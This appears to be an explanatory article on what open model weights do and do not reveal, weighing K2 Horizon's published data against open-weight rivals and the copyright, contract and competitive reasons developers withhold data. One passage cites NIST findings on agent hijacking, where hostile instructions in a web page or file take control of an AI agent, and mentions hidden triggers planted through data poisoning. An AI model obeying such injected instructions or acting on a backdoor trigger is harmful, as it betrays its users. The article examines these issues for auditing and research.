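Much research also needs only a model's weights. People can measure a model's abilities, fine-tune it, examine its internal activity and test its defences without the training data. For example, the K2 Team didn't need the training data for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash to compare their safety as agents with K2 Horizon's.

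Users seem to agree that the weights are what matter. Xinhua reported in July that Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. Cornelißen found that each K2 Horizon model had between 151 and 220 downloads the day after launch. One day's figures are weak evidence of a new model's eventual popularity, but the large Chinese share shows that secret data hasn't stopped people from downloading models.

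However, these are all advantages over closed models. K2 Horizon's weights can also run on a hospital's own machines, and anyone may host them. A fully open model offers everything an open-weight model does, so for most users the choice depends on which model works better. At launch, K2 Horizon scored about ten points below the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index, which is a good reason for a company that never intends to look at the data to choose Kimi K3.

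### What people can't learn from weights

Landay accepts that open weights are progress, but he calls them "open distribution" and not an open model. People who download the weights still can't see what the developer trained the model on or why it behaves as it does.

For example, an outsider with only K2 Horizon's weights could have noticed the /workspace fault but would have had to guess at its cause.

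Political bias is harder to trace. If a model gives an evasive answer about a historical event, its developer may have filtered accounts of the event out of the pre-training text, or may have trained the model in post-training to avoid the subject. Researchers can partly investigate this with the weights alone, by fine-tuning the model to answer freely and checking whether it can describe what happened. If it can't, they would need the training data to tell whether the developer removed the accounts or the model just failed to learn from them.

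Contamination is another problem. ETH Zurich's researchers could search K2 Think's post-training data for test questions, but not the training data of the Qwen model it was built on. If a model's training data is secret, a high score might reflect skill or memorized answers. New test questions help distinguish the two, but only until developers train on them too.

In a panel that AI Engineer summarised after its 2026 World's Fair, speakers suggested that weights alone reveal much about training data but, according to the summary, offered no method for establishing the data's complete origin this way. Researchers can sometimes get a model to recite a passage, which shows that the passage was probably in the data, but a failure to recite it is only weak evidence that the passage was absent.

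The evidence on hidden flaws is mixed. Tunguz cites a finding by the US standards agency NIST that Chinese models were 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking, in which hostile instructions in a web page or file take control of an AI agent. NIST tests models' behavior, which doesn't require access to their training data. Publishing the data doesn't prevent the flaw either, since K2 Horizon did no better than Kimi K3 against injected instructions. The argument for publishing data is much stronger for hidden triggers like those in the poisoning experiments, because auditors can search the data for planted documents.

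Landay also argues that published research helps people learn to build models. He notes that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from research that others could study and improve. Developers can already learn some of this from the Chinese laboratories' papers, as K2 Horizon's borrowed designs show. The papers are less useful for post-training, where IDC thinks leading laboratories get much of their practical advantage. Without open tools for that stage, IDC argues, open weights remain "static artifacts". IFM's reinforcement-learning software and task generators help more with post-training than its web text does.

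Even Landay doesn't insist that developers release every training document. Stanford HAI's standard accepts "a thoroughly documented, auditable account" of the training data instead. A good account would help people build a similar model, but it wouldn't let ETH's researchers search the data for a test question.

### Why developers keep their data private

Copyright is the most obvious reason. In its 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model, Meta listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its sources. The comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta that July and used the disclosure as evidence. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training text only as a new mix of publicly available data. Meta had probably written most of that description before the lawsuit, so the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change. But developers could see from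 the case that naming their sources could help copyright holders sue them.

Publishing the text itself is even riskier, because the developer then distributes copies as well as training on them. NVIDIA gives this as its reason for restricting access to its web data. IFM likewise said at launch that it would describe data it couldn't redistribute.

Contracts can also prevent publication. NVIDIA withholds material it got from vendors, and its own terms forbid recipients of its restricted datasets from sharing them. A developer who wants to publish everything therefore has to avoid such data or negotiate different terms.

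OpenAI stated the competitive motive most clearly in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, a closed model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons for not describing the dataset, architecture or training method. Companies that release weights have the same competitive reason to protect their data. A rival can quickly copy a published architecture, but building a good dataset may take months of filtering and expensive text generation.

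Releasing weights, by contrast, can help a company compete. Krywko suggests that it made sense for Moonshot, which couldn't serve all its customers, because other companies could run K3 on their own computers and spread it further. AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosystem and the future of AI bootstrapping*, an interview with former Hugging Face employee Tiezhen Wang, adds that Chinese laboratories use openness to attract attention and talent. Publishing training data would bring in few extra customers. IFM belongs to a university and gains more from being useful to researchers, which helps explain why it publishes more.

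Some developers may withhold their post-training data to hide distillation, the practice of copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported in October that others had attempted this with Claude on an industrial scale. Publishing the data would expose any company that had trained on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms. This remains an allegation, and a model that calls itself Claude isn't proof of it. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi points out that if the claims are true, open models partly rely on work that closed developers paid for. That would make open models cheaper to build than they look, and harder to sustain if closed developers succeed in blocking distillation.

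Cost is a weaker excuse for withholding text. IFM's entire published collection takes up 21.6 TB, a small amount for a company that trains large models. Checkpoints can take up far more space. At 16 bits per parameter, one copy of Kimi K3 would take up about 5.6 TB, so publishing 68 checkpoints, as IFM did for its flagship, would require about 380 TB. Preparing a release also takes staff time, and IFM didn't publish its full inventory until two months after the launch.
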